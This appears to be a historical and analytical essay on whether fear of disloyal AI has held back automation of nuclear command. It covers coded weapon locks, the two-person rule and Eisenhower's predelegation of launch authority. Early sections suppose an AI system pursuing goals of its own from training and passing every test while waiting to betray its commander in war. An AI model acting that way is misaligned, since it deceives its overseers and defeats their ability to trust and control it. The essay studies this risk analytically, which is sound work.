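# Whether fear of disloyal AI restrains the automation of military and state command

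## What the question asks and how to test it

Command and control is the arrangement of people, procedures and equipment through which a state's leaders direct its armed forces. For decades governments have handed parts of that work to machines. Computers sort radar returns into attacks and false alarms, coded locks keep a warhead from arming, and some missiles home in on a target without further orders. Each time, commanders come to depend on a machine that may not do what they want. It may break, an enemy may have tampered with it, or the company that made it may withdraw it. An artificial intelligence (AI) system may also act on aims of its own that it picked up in training.

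The question is whether fear of disloyal AI has led states to keep people in decisions they could otherwise have automated. The presence of people in missile launch centres is weak evidence that it has, because states may keep people in such roles for other reasons. The law may require someone who can answer for the decision, the machine may have cost too much, or an air force may have wanted to keep its pilots. Telling these reasons apart requires some vocabulary, most of it from the study of nuclear weapons, and a way to compare the risk from machines with the risk from people.

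### Always and never

In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, testimony to a US Senate committee, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) described what he calls the always/never dilemma. For deterrence to work, a government needs high assurance that it can always strike when it decides to, even after a devastating attack. Otherwise an enemy might hope to disable the whole arsenal in one attack, and would have reason to try early in a crisis. But a single detonation could start a catastrophe, so the government also needs high assurance that no weapon will ever go off by accident or without authority. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, sets out the same two requirements in nearly the same words.

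Steps to ensure that nuclear weapons can be fired when ordered tend to weaken safeguards against unauthorized or mistaken use, and vice versa. Giving lower commanders the codes and the authority to fire prevents an enemy from disabling the arsenal by destroying the capital, but it also lets more people fire without permission or in confusion. If the codes stay in the capital, an attack there may destroy them. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians keep tighter control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones, and call the result a trilemma.

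Positive control refers to measures that ensure authorised use happens, such as a radio network that survives bombing. Negative control refers to measures that prevent accidental or unauthorised use, such as a permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming without a code from higher authority. The Pentagon also uses "positive control" more loosely to mean having a weapon securely in hand, but the narrower sense is the useful one here. *Use Control*, an official definition from the US Department of Energy, covers both allowing timely authorised use and blocking or at least delaying unauthorised detonation.

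A related distinction is between assertive control, where the political leadership keeps the ability to fire, and delegative control, where it passes that ability down to lower commanders. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (nuclear command, control and communications), explains how the two differ when contact with the leadership breaks. An assertive system fails safe, meaning the weapons stay unusable, while a delegative system fails deadly, meaning whoever holds the weapons can still use them. Britain's Trident missile submarines are an example of delegation, since the crew has everything it needs aboard to launch. Narang argues that scholars have sorted states too rigidly into these two categories. He thinks all states pass down the ability to fire at some point, but differ in whether they do so in peacetime, early in a crisis, or deep into a war. The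 same caution applies to machines, since a system that requires a human order in peacetime may have a wartime setting that does not.

Fear of decapitation, an attack that kills the leadership or cuts it off from its forces, lies behind much of this. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, lists two ways to secure a decision to retaliate: the leaders survive long enough to give the order, or they have already given commanders permission to act under stated conditions (predelegation). Automation is a third way. Feaver and Geers suggest that an automated response may be the counterpart of nuclear predelegation for computer attacks, which can do their damage before any officer has assessed the evidence.

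The usual terms for automated weapons describe a person's role in a "loop", meaning one round of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. For example, a gun turret might track a target but fire only when a guard presses a button. With a human on the loop, the turret fires by itself while the guard watches and can stop it.

These labels are ambiguous. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to give them up, uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates to keep a car's distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is all of driving, since the driver steers and chooses when to switch the system on, but is on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed combat aircraft that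 the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. The pilot of the crewed aircraft would decide what the uncrewed one should do, and the uncrewed one would work out how to do it. Whether that pilot is in the loop depends on how the loop is defined. A ministry can therefore keep the phrase "human in the loop" in its policy for years while humans become less directly involved in firing. Determining whether automation went up or down requires naming a specific step and comparing who or what performed it before and after.

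### What "disloyal" covers

A disloyal system, broadly, is an automated system that serves someone or something other than its authorised commander, or does not carry out that commander's orders. People who worry about disloyal AI may mean any of four things.

Malfunction is the most ordinary. A sensor mistakes a flock of birds for aircraft, or a program freezes when the order arrives.

Subversion is secret interference, by an enemy or an insider, that changes what a system does. Feaver and Geers recount a case from 2008, when the US military found malicious code on the networks of Central Command, its headquarters for the Middle East. The code had reached unclassified, classified, and command-and-control systems. It got in when someone plugged a flash drive into a military laptop in the region. Investigators presumed that a foreign intelligence agency, perhaps a Russian one, was behind it,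 but could not confirm this.

Supplier influence is the power of a company or country to shape, limit or withdraw a system it makes. The maker can write limits on use into the contract, build them into the product, or stop sending updates during a war. This influence need not be secret, and the buyer may have known about it before buying the system.

The fourth worry is that a system will pursue goals of its own. The training that made it capable has also given it aims that differ from its commander's, and it acts on them when it can, even though nobody has tampered with it and the supplier wants nothing from it. Much writing on AI safety calls such a system misaligned. This is the newest of the worries, and officials thinking about locks and relays in 1960 are unlikely to have had it in mind.

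A malfunction is not disloyalty in the strict sense, because a broken machine is not working for anyone else. Scholars of nuclear command draw the same distinction for people. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) follows Feaver's earlier work in separating accidental use, which comes from sloppy handling or faulty design, from unauthorised use, in which someone decides to fire without permission. That person may be an officer who subverts the chain of command for private ends, or a field commander who fires because defeat is near and nothing else will stop it, and who may well believe that the leadership would want this.

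Malfunction and sabotage are much harder to tell apart from the command post. If a missile fails to launch on order, or a turret fires on a friendly aircraft, the cause could be a bad circuit or a saboteur, who has every reason to make the damage look like a bad circuit. The immediate loss is the same in both cases, and inspection will not always reveal the cause, since Davis notes that nuclear command now depends on software too complex for anyone to verify fully.

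The cause of a failure matters because a good test record is decent evidence against malfunction but rather poor evidence against deliberate betrayal. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails by testing it many times, but an enemy who controls a system will let it pass every test and wait for the day of the attack. In principle, a supplier with a grievance could do the same, as could a system with its own aims and some ability to tell when it is being tested.

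### Comparing machines with people

Suppose a government has to choose whether people or a machine will take the last step toward some military action. The following rule and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let A be the loss from failing to act when action is due, multiplied by the chance that such a situation arises. Let N be the loss from acting when action is not due, multiplied in the same way by the chance of that situation. People fail to act when they should with probability q, and machines with probability r. Machines act when they should not with probability p, and people with probability h. The expected loss with people in charge is then qA + hN, and with the machine in charge it is rA + pN. Automation is the better choice when the machine's total is smaller, which rearranges to

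(q − r)A > (p − h)N.

The left side is the loss the machine avoids by acting where people would have failed to. The right side is the extra loss from its wrongful actions. The example runs as follows with A = 100 and N = 1,000.

| | Fails to act when action is due | Acts when action is not due | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | q = 0.3 | h = 0.005 | 30 + 5 = 35 |
| Machine | r = 0.05 | p = 0.02 | 5 + 20 = 25 |

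The left side of the inequality comes to 25 and the right side to 15, so automation is the better choice, even though the machine is four times as likely as people to act wrongly and N is ten times A. People become the better choice only once p passes 0.03. A government could therefore conclude, sincerely and on good evidence, that its machine is 50 percent more dangerous than it had thought, and still be right by its own estimates to keep automating.

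Changing the figures for people affects the answer just as much. If better bunkers and radios lower q from 0.3 to 0.2, the two sides are equal at 15 and the case for the machine disappears, even though nobody has learned anything new about the machine. If the leadership comes to fear decapitation more and raises q to 0.6, the left side rises to 55 and the government can accept any p under 0.06. Doubts about officers work in the same direction. Raising h from 0.005 to 0.015 moves the limit on p from 0.03 to 0.04. Such doubts have some basis in history. During the generals' revolt in French Algeria in 1961, the fate of a nuclear test device depended on the general in charge of it, who considered a request from the rebels before deciding not to join them.

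The weight a leader gives to distrust of machines therefore depends on how much he distrusts people and fears decapitation. If he badly fears both, he may hand over a great deal to a machine he does not much trust. *The governor's dilemma*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, describes a general form of this problem, in which anyone who governs through agents has to trade their competence against control over them, because capable agents gain leverage and tight control makes agents less capable. A ruler choosing between a colonel and a computer has to assess that trade-off for each and compare the results.

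Governments measure parts of this. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, which his institute obtained under freedom-of-information law. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and do everything needed to commit a weapon within the time allowed. This probability is close to 1 − q, but the clock starts only when the message goes out, and the estimate leaves out the possibility that nobody survives to send one. The results are secret. Hayes suspects that the methods overstate how well the system would work in a real war, which would make the true q higher than the official one.

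To guard against wrongful action, the Department of Defense publishes design limits for nuclear weapons. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident, such as a plane crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million. These limits cover physical mishaps. For deliberate misuse by someone with access, the department relies on procedures rather than a numerical limit. It screens staff for loyalty, integrity and trustworthiness, and requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon.

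The rule treats the probabilities as fixed, which suits malfunction but not subversion, where r might be close to zero in every exercise and close to one in an actual war. It also ignores the way failures cluster, since the same flaw can sit in every copy of a program, whereas large numbers of officers seldom defect at once. Some leaders will refuse to average at all when N includes the end of their country. And the rule offers only two options, but a government that puts p at 0.04 could also spend money on testing, encryption or a different supplier until p falls below 0.03. That is often cheaper than going back to people, which is a reason to expect fear of disloyal machines to lead to safeguards much more often than to less automation.

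### What would count as evidence

To show that this fear restrained a state, a case has to pass three tests.

First, the fear must appear in minutes, orders, memoranda or testimony by the people who made the decision, from around the time they made it. Recollections from decades later are weaker evidence, and a scholar's summary is weaker still. Feaver gave the senators such a summary when he told them that a launch system with no people in it had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had understood it to be "foolhardy in the extreme". The reason he gives concerns human judgment, since people bring risks but can also catch and reduce them. A leader could accept that reason without ever having worried that the machine might serve somebody else.

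The degree of automation also has to change. Either people take back a step that a machine used to perform, or the state declines to automate a step that it could have. New safeguards, a new supplier or a new sentence in a policy document do not count, though they are worth recording because they show what the fear led to instead. The 2008 intrusion, for example, caused real fear about the subversion of command systems in particular. The Pentagon responded with a large clean-up operation and a worldwide ban on flash drives, but nothing in Feaver and Geers's account suggests that it gave any of the networks' work back to people.

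Crews' actual behavior matters here as much as their orders. Feaver warns of a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find ways around them, often without their superiors knowing. A rule that a person must approve each shot has little effect if that person has learned to approve everything.

Finally, no other explanation should fit the facts better. The usual alternatives are law, accountability, cost and a military service's interest in keeping its own people and budget. Accident prevention can also be mistaken for distrust of automation, as American warheads show. Each contains a switch that opens only on a particular coded signal of human intent. The Department of Defense forbids storing that signal in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The handbook's explanation concerns accidents rather than disloyalty. The code has to be one that lightning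 or static electricity could not imitate, and the switch has to stay shut until somebody deliberately opens it.

Comparing cases helps with this last test, as Arceneaux's study of India and Pakistan shows. In the early 1990s, when there was little data on the newer nuclear states, Feaver proposed that outside threats and civil-military relations would shape how those states controlled their weapons. Arceneaux found that the measures of outside threat either hardly differed between India and Pakistan or only weakly predicted their arrangements, so they could not explain why those arrangements diverged. Civil-military relations did matter, but in the opposite direction from the one Feaver expected. The same reasoning applies to fear of disloyal machines. If two states feared subversion equally and only one kept a person at the controls, fear alone does not explain the difference.

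These tests are strict and favor the answer no. Nuclear command is among the most secret things any state does, and a fear strong enough to stop anyone from proposing automation would leave no proposal in the archive and no memo rejecting one. Where the records contain no evidence either way, it is fair to call the case undecided.

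## American locks on nuclear weapons and the officers who resisted them

The first American dispute over control of nuclear weapons was about which people should hold them and did not involve machines. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of making and keeping the bombs, and only the president could order it to hand any to the armed forces. Wellerstein (2019) points out in *NC3 Decision Making* that President Harry Truman controlled the use of the weapons in those years by not giving them to the military.

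The armed forces objected almost at once to civilian custody of the bombs. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an internal account once classified top secret, traces the dispute through memoranda. In late 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the military's liaison committee with the commission, wrote that the services could be ready to use the bombs at all times only if they had custody of the finished weapons. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. The services replied in a 1948 memorandum that where two masters control one function, "there is room for failure to act". Confusion could cause such a failure even without disobedience. Truman sided with the civilians in July 1948.

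Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, then gradually handed the weapons over to the military. The commission had never had enough staff to look after them alone. At one storage site in about 1950, it had eleven employees alongside roughly 500 military personnel. When the Korean War began, Truman let the Air Force keep bombs in Britain and Guam without their capsules, the removable pieces of nuclear material that made them work. The capsules stayed in the United States, so nobody overseas could set off a nuclear explosion until an aircraft delivered them. In 1951 Truman sent a small number of complete weapons to Guam, and in 1953 Eisenhower began sending capsules overseas to match the bombs already there.

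For a while, Eisenhower kept weapons above 600 kilotons, some forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, in the commission's custody. From 1955 they went to military bases, but a civilian custodian lived on each base, and nobody could put a capsule into one of these bombs unless he approved and was present. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained that this slowed their units down, and a practice alert in June 1955 had already shown serious delays in transferring weapons. The commission gave way in steps. In 1956 it agreed to an automatic transfer in a declared emergency, in 1957 military officers took over as its custodians, and in February 1959 Eisenhower gave the armed forces custody of every weapon at a forward base. The commission kept only a central reserve, which its custodians would release on receiving a written order with the right code word.

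### The inspection of 1960

By then allies held the weapons nearest the Soviet Union as much as Americans did. Under a 1957 NATO plan, the United States supplied nuclear warheads for allied aircraft and missiles, while American detachments kept custody of the warheads. The Pentagon defined custody to mean that anyone without authority would need "an act of force" to get a weapon. During 1960 NATO's commander put some allied squadrons on alert. Each had two aircraft loaded with American bombs and ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Representative Chet Holifield, of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, conceded that an American guard beside a parked plane might count as custody, but he told a hearing that February that he had no doubt the United States lost custody once the plane took off.

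Holifield led a small group to Europe that November and December, visiting more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In his letter to the new president, John F. Kennedy, he called the custody system "fictional" and warned of accidental and unauthorised detonations (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). In its report, the group recommended many changes, including better protection against rifle fire and a coded lock on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

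In a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield said it had worried him that the Americans at one base depended on local commercial telephone lines to reach their commander in Paris. He also said that American custody was a "token" and that some host governments were unstable or, he believed, infiltrated by communists. On this trip Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, suggested an electronic device whose master control would stay with Americans, in case someone seized the weapons or there was "a Colonel's Revolt". Holifield was also thinking of France, where gunmen had just riddled President de Gaulle's car with bullets, and he asked who might inherit French weapons if the next attempt succeeded.

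These were fears about people: foreign officers, spies, saboteurs, and a mob at the gate. American guards were under suspicion too, but mainly because there were so few of them.

### How the lock works

A permissive action link is a lock that does the job the commission's custodian had done with his code word. In rough outline, technicians set a number in the earliest locks, and a higher headquarters held it so that the unit with the weapon did not know it. While shut, the lock blocked a circuit or socket needed to arm the weapon. If the president authorised use, the number would travel down the chain of command with the order, and the custodian or crew would enter it to open the lock. Opening the lock did not fire the weapon. The crew still had to arm and deliver it, and sensors inside checked for the acceleration, free fall or pressure that a real flight would produce.

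A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, and a patient thief could try them all, so designers lengthened the codes and limited the number of guesses. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, lists a progression from plain combination locks to four-digit, six-digit and then twelve-digit switches, with later models locking up after a set number of wrong tries. If a lock allowed ten tries, a thief guessing at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a four-digit code and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit one. Some six-digit switches also accept more than one code.

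A thief with time and a workshop might cut around the lock instead of guessing the code, so designers later buried the lock deep inside the weapon. In slides on these locks, the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a good one to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

### What Kennedy ordered

Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 on 6 June 1962. It committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons sent or due to be sent to NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces. A memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, attached to the order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), listed four possible purposes for a lock: to stop a lone psychotic, to satisfy the law on American control, to prevent unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces" in a crisis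 or in battle, and to make a weapon useless to a group or country that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures already dealt with the first danger, at least in part. The locks available in 1962 could not fully deal with the last danger, because captors could take their time working on a stolen weapon unless it destroyed itself when they tampered with it. He still expected the locks to add protection against a lone psychotic, probably enough to be decisive, and he was certain that they would deter troops who held the weapons from using them without orders. He excluded the legal and political question from his review.

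The hardware was a hurried compromise. Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the weapon needed to detonate. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would be kept in safes built to destroy their contents. Wiesner estimated that the widest programme, which Kennedy chose, would cost about $23 million and be fully installed by August 1964. In March 1963, the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority.

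NATO's Davy Crockett, a small nuclear projectile that infantry could fire from near the front line, was too small for the locks of the day and got none, although few weapons were easier for an enemy to capture or more tempting for a desperate lieutenant to fire. The larger omission was everything outside NATO, including the bombers and missiles that Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear strike force, kept in the United States. At sea, the programme covered bombs for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters, but Wiesner's list did not include missile submarines.

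### Two people in the room

The two-person rule adds protection against people who may have the code to a weapon's lock, or who work near the weapon every day. Each member of the pair must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, an underground post controlling long-range missiles in the American interior, two officers had to turn keys at the same moment in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew elsewhere normally had to do the same. At NATO bases in 1962, allied personnel helped enforce the rule on the Americans.

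If each officer independently had a one in a thousand chance of turning a key without orders, the chance of both doing so would be one in a million. But people in the same bunker hear the same rumours, and one may persuade or threaten the other, so the true figure is higher. A lock whose code is kept hundreds of miles away still works if the whole crew is disloyal.

The rule also reduces readiness. If each officer has a one in ten chance of balking at a valid order, a pair will fail to launch 19 times in 100, since either officer can stop the launch. Strategic Air Command accepted that risk with its own crews. Locks also risked blocking a valid launch, but officers fought them much harder than they fought the rule.

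### The commanders' case

The Joint Chiefs had told Congress's investigators that the weapons in Europe were safe enough for the job they had to do, and that no single device could make them both safer and more ready for use. Engineers changed the lock's name from "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link" partly to make it sound less like a restriction, though Holifield was still using the earlier name in 1962.

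General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the fullest statement of the officers' fear in these papers at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962. He granted that the locks were useful in some places. But he said communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and he did not want American troops holding weapons that would not work because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. He said a device rushed into service could leave the troops "disarmed in effect".

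Holifield, the congressman who had done most to bring the locks about, largely agreed with him. He thought Kennedy had gone too far by ordering locks for American ships, where no foreigner could get at the weapons and a lock might only cause delay. Holifield wanted the locks to stop saboteurs and spies, and said he did not want them as a general fail-safe.

The previous section's comparison of people and machines helps to show why the two men could favour locks in one place and oppose them in another. In that invented example, failing to fire when ordered counted as a loss of 100 and had a probability of 0.3 for people, while firing wrongly counted as a loss of 1,000 and had a probability of 0.005. Suppose a lock prevents four in five wrongful firings, and let c be the chance that the code never reaches a crew that would otherwise have fired as ordered. The lock cuts the expected loss from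 wrongful firing from 5 to 1, but adds 0.7 × c × 100, or 70c, to the expected loss from failing to fire. It is worth having only if c is below 4/70, or about 6 percent. At an allied base where wrongful firing is four times as likely, the lock cuts that expected loss by 16 instead of 4, so it is worth having until c reaches about 23 percent. An officer who thought one code in ten would fail to reach its crew could consistently want locks in Turkey but not on an American carrier.

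Wiesner had tried to answer the worry that locks would reduce readiness. He wrote that a headquarters at any level could hold the code, and that if necessary the American custodian beside the weapon could hold it himself, which would fully restore the unit's earlier readiness. This was a sensible reply to a general, but it weakened the case for the lock, because a custodian who holds the code is restrained by the two-person rule and his own conscience, while the lock stops only the people around him. Wiesner also reported general agreement that hardware this simple would not make the weapons less reliable, though Lemnitzer, speaking four months later, was plainly less sure.

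In 1956 the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, cited warnings of local sabotage as a reason to give commanders complete weapons sooner, and Holifield later cited saboteurs as a reason for locks. A lock gives a saboteur something new to attack, since anyone who secretly changed the stored numbers could disable a squadron without touching a warhead. That would be subversion of a machine in the strict sense, but Lemnitzer did not raise it in his exchange with Holifield. He spoke of haste, destroyed headquarters and failed communications.

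### Minuteman and the zeros

Strategic Air Command had further reasons to resist. Its weapons were on American soil, so the argument about allies did not apply, and its plans assumed that Washington might be destroyed within minutes. Some commanders had advance permission to fire if that happened. Feaver and Geers observe that such permission is worthless if a coded lock blocks the officer, because he must already have everything he needs to fire. In August 1963, more than a year after Kennedy's order for NATO, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on locks for the missile until a feasibility report arrived.

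Minuteman crews eventually needed a code to launch their missiles, but how that code was set is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set it to eight zeros and kept it there until 1977. He recalled a checklist on which crews had to confirm that the dials showed only zeros. About a decade after Blair published this account, the Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile.

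Part of the confusion is about which lock Blair meant. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004), a reply to Blair's article, distinguishes a permissive action link, which is built into the warhead, from a launch control, which governs the missile carrying it. Blair's zeros belonged to a launch control. If Blair is right, Strategic Air Command had neutralised a barrier to launching missiles, but nobody had opened a lock inside a warhead, and the crews still had to turn their keys together.

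Blair's claim deserves some weight because he had worked in the launch centres and was describing his own routine. It also fits what officers had been saying since 1962. Bellovin thought Blair had muddled his terms, but was not surprised by the zeros given how much the Pentagon feared a malfunction. The Air Force has flatly denied the claim, though perhaps only in a narrow sense. It has never enabled a Minuteman for a wartime launch with any code, so its statement could be literally true even if the dials stood at zero for years. The checklist would settle the question. Until it or similar evidence turns up, I would call the story probable but unproved, and no argument should rely heavily on it.

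Bellovin goes further and says the original locks "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". That is fair for Minuteman crews, whom Kennedy's order did not cover, but too strong for the whole programme. Wiesner's list includes unauthorised use by American forces, and the order put locks on their weapons too.

### The submarines

The Navy resisted locks the longest. Throughout the Cold War, its missile submarines had none that needed a code from shore. A submerged boat is hard to reach by radio even in peacetime, and the Navy argued that a lost message should not disable the weapons most likely to survive an attack. It relied instead on the fact that a launch took the cooperation of several officers and much of the crew. The Navy changed the system only in the 1990s, so that the crew needed a combination, sent with the launch order, to open the safe holding a key they could not fire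 without.

By the tests set out earlier, the locks are a poor example of distrust of machines holding back automation. The fear that led to them is well documented and dates from the time of the decision, but it was a fear of allied colonels, thieves, spies and unsteady or desperate soldiers. The locks moved a step of control from a guard with a code word to a mechanism, which increased automation, although it automated restraint rather than firing.

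The officers' resistance comes closer to a fear of disloyal machines. They did fear that a device would fail them in war, and for about thirty years the Navy relied on its crews for a check that a machine could have made. But they feared that the weapon would not obey because headquarters had been destroyed or the code never came, not that the lock might be working for someone else. The services' own interests explain the resistance about as well. Commanders accepted the two-person rule, which could also stop a valid launch, perhaps because it left the decision with people they had trained and could replace, while a lock moved it to whoever held the code.

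## American presidents' advance permission to use nuclear weapons

A coded lock is useful only if somebody in authority survives to send the code. During the 1950s, President Eisenhower prepared for the chance that nobody in authority would survive by telling a few senior commanders in advance when they could use nuclear weapons without asking him. This predelegation was among the most closely held secrets in Washington for decades. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from papers that the National Security Archive, a private research institute, has got the government to release since 1998, and from the official volumes of the State Department's Office of the Historian.

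### From air defence to general permission

The earliest permission was for shooting down bombers. In March 1955 an advisory panel on surprise attack reported to the National Security Council, the president's senior committee on defence and foreign policy. The panel wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament of American air defence and, as the National Security Archive recounts, asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". It also wanted defenders to engage bombers far from their targets, as soon as warning systems had identified them, and calling the White House first would have let the bombers come closer.

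General policy followed a year later in NSC 5602/1, the Council's basic statement of security policy for 1956. Under paragraph 11, the armed forces were to treat nuclear weapons as part of the ordinary arsenal and use them as the president authorised. In March Eisenhower took note of a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the subject and approved the paragraph with one more sentence, which The President and the Bomb, an online collection of documents on presidential control, reproduces: "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President." The addition established that permission could be given in advance, and only by the president, but did not itself give any commander permission.

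In April 1956, Eisenhower gave the armed forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against air attack over the United States, its territories and its coastal air defence zones. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, written in 1958 by the National Security Council's executive secretary, lists these places along with another item that censors still withhold. Detailed procedures for the air defence forces followed in December 1956.

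By early 1957 officials were drafting a much wider permission. Wellerstein (2020), in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, summarises a version from that February. It covered commanders who could not obtain a decision from the president, and also cases where, in the commander's own judgement, time and circumstances did not permit one. This second condition was loose, since an officer could meet it even if his communications were working. The drafters ruled out nuclear defence against minor attacks or on behalf of minor forces, limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president.

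Eisenhower approved the final authorisation on 22 May 1957. By Lay's account, it allowed the use of nuclear weapons to defend the United States against attack by air or sea, to defend American forces abroad against Soviet or Chinese bloc forces, and in circumstances involving a nuclear attack on the continental United States. Authority could extend no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. The authorisation took effect only after the Pentagon had written instructions for carrying it out, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them. That took another two and a half years, largely because Eisenhower kept sending the drafts back.

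### How Eisenhower tightened the wording

*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a discussion of the instructions at a meeting in June 1958. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that they would leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower was more worried about who would hold the authority. He thought that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that the need for a fast response might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody.

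Lay reviewed the next draft that September and found several weak points. The drafters had defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat, but gave the example of a single submerged submarine trying to enter a major American harbour. They also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether it could instead come from a Middle Eastern country. He also pointed out that permission to hit attacking forces inside Soviet territory could turn defence into retaliation once weapons had a long range.

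Gordon Gray, the president's special assistant for national security, took the draft to Eisenhower on 10 September, and they discussed it for about an hour and a half. According to Gray's account, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*, the president emphatically rejected the submarine example. The Navy had other ways to deal with a submarine it had found, and Eisenhower thought the intrusion was much like American planes flying over the Caspian Sea. He also refused to let commanders strike the Soviet Union over an attack on American forces that did not threaten the continental United States.

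He then spoke at some length about nuclear strikes launched on false information, recalling Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. He would not accept the section on retaliation until it specified a means of authentication, so that a commander "in fact knew" that a nuclear attack on the country had occurred. He also wanted the general condition tightened so that officers could act only when the urgency of time and circumstances "clearly" did not permit a decision by the president. Under that wording, a commander who was unsure whether he had time to call was supposed to call, but only his own discipline would make him do it.

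Eisenhower also feared losing the power to strike back. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* records that in November 1956 he asked for a considerable number of weapons in "safe reserve", because keeping too many at forward bases might endanger retaliation after an attack. Both concerns came up in a White House conversation on 19 December 1958, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Eisenhower said he felt there was "increasing lack of control" over the weapons as the services spread them around the world. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that dispersal did reduce control, but that weapons stored elsewhere might not reach commanders in time.

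When the group turned to the revised instructions, Eisenhower asked whether a commander would decide, after a submarine hit an aircraft carrier with two torpedoes, that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He mentioned the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident he did not want officers to turn into a major war. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, answered that the paper set out only principles, and that the president would approve each commander's instructions separately. Eisenhower kept the paper for further study instead of signing it.

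In November 1959 Eisenhower still worried that the language might amount to "giving license" to the Pentagon and its commanders, according to Burr, who cites a letter to Thomas Gates, Quarles's successor. Eisenhower told Gates that he had written parts of the instructions himself, and asked him to brief the commanders so that all were "of one mind" about what the instructions meant.

### What the commanders could do

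In late 1959 the Joint Chiefs sent their instructions to the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in the Atlantic and Europe. All three commanders could use nuclear weapons to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States. They could also respond to an attack on American forces abroad, but only when Soviet or Chinese forces struck major American forces with the evident intention of making them militarily ineffective, according to the National Security Archive (2001). An attack on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear, so a conventional offensive that was overwhelming American troops in West Germany could qualify. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons, all of them three- or four-star officers, according to Feaver and Geers.

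McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote the clearest short account of the rules in a September 1964 memorandum, *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons*, available from the National Security Archive. He was describing an updated version of the rules that Johnson had approved that March and understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

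| Situation | Contact with the president | What commanders could strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | Not required if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not required if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, with retaliation to follow | Every effort required | The Soviet Union |
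| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy attributed the looser rules for defensive use to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was a far less serious decision when they would hit only military forces. Commanders defending against attack in the air or at sea could therefore judge for themselves that there was no time to call the president, but they could retaliate with nuclear weapons only if he could not be reached.

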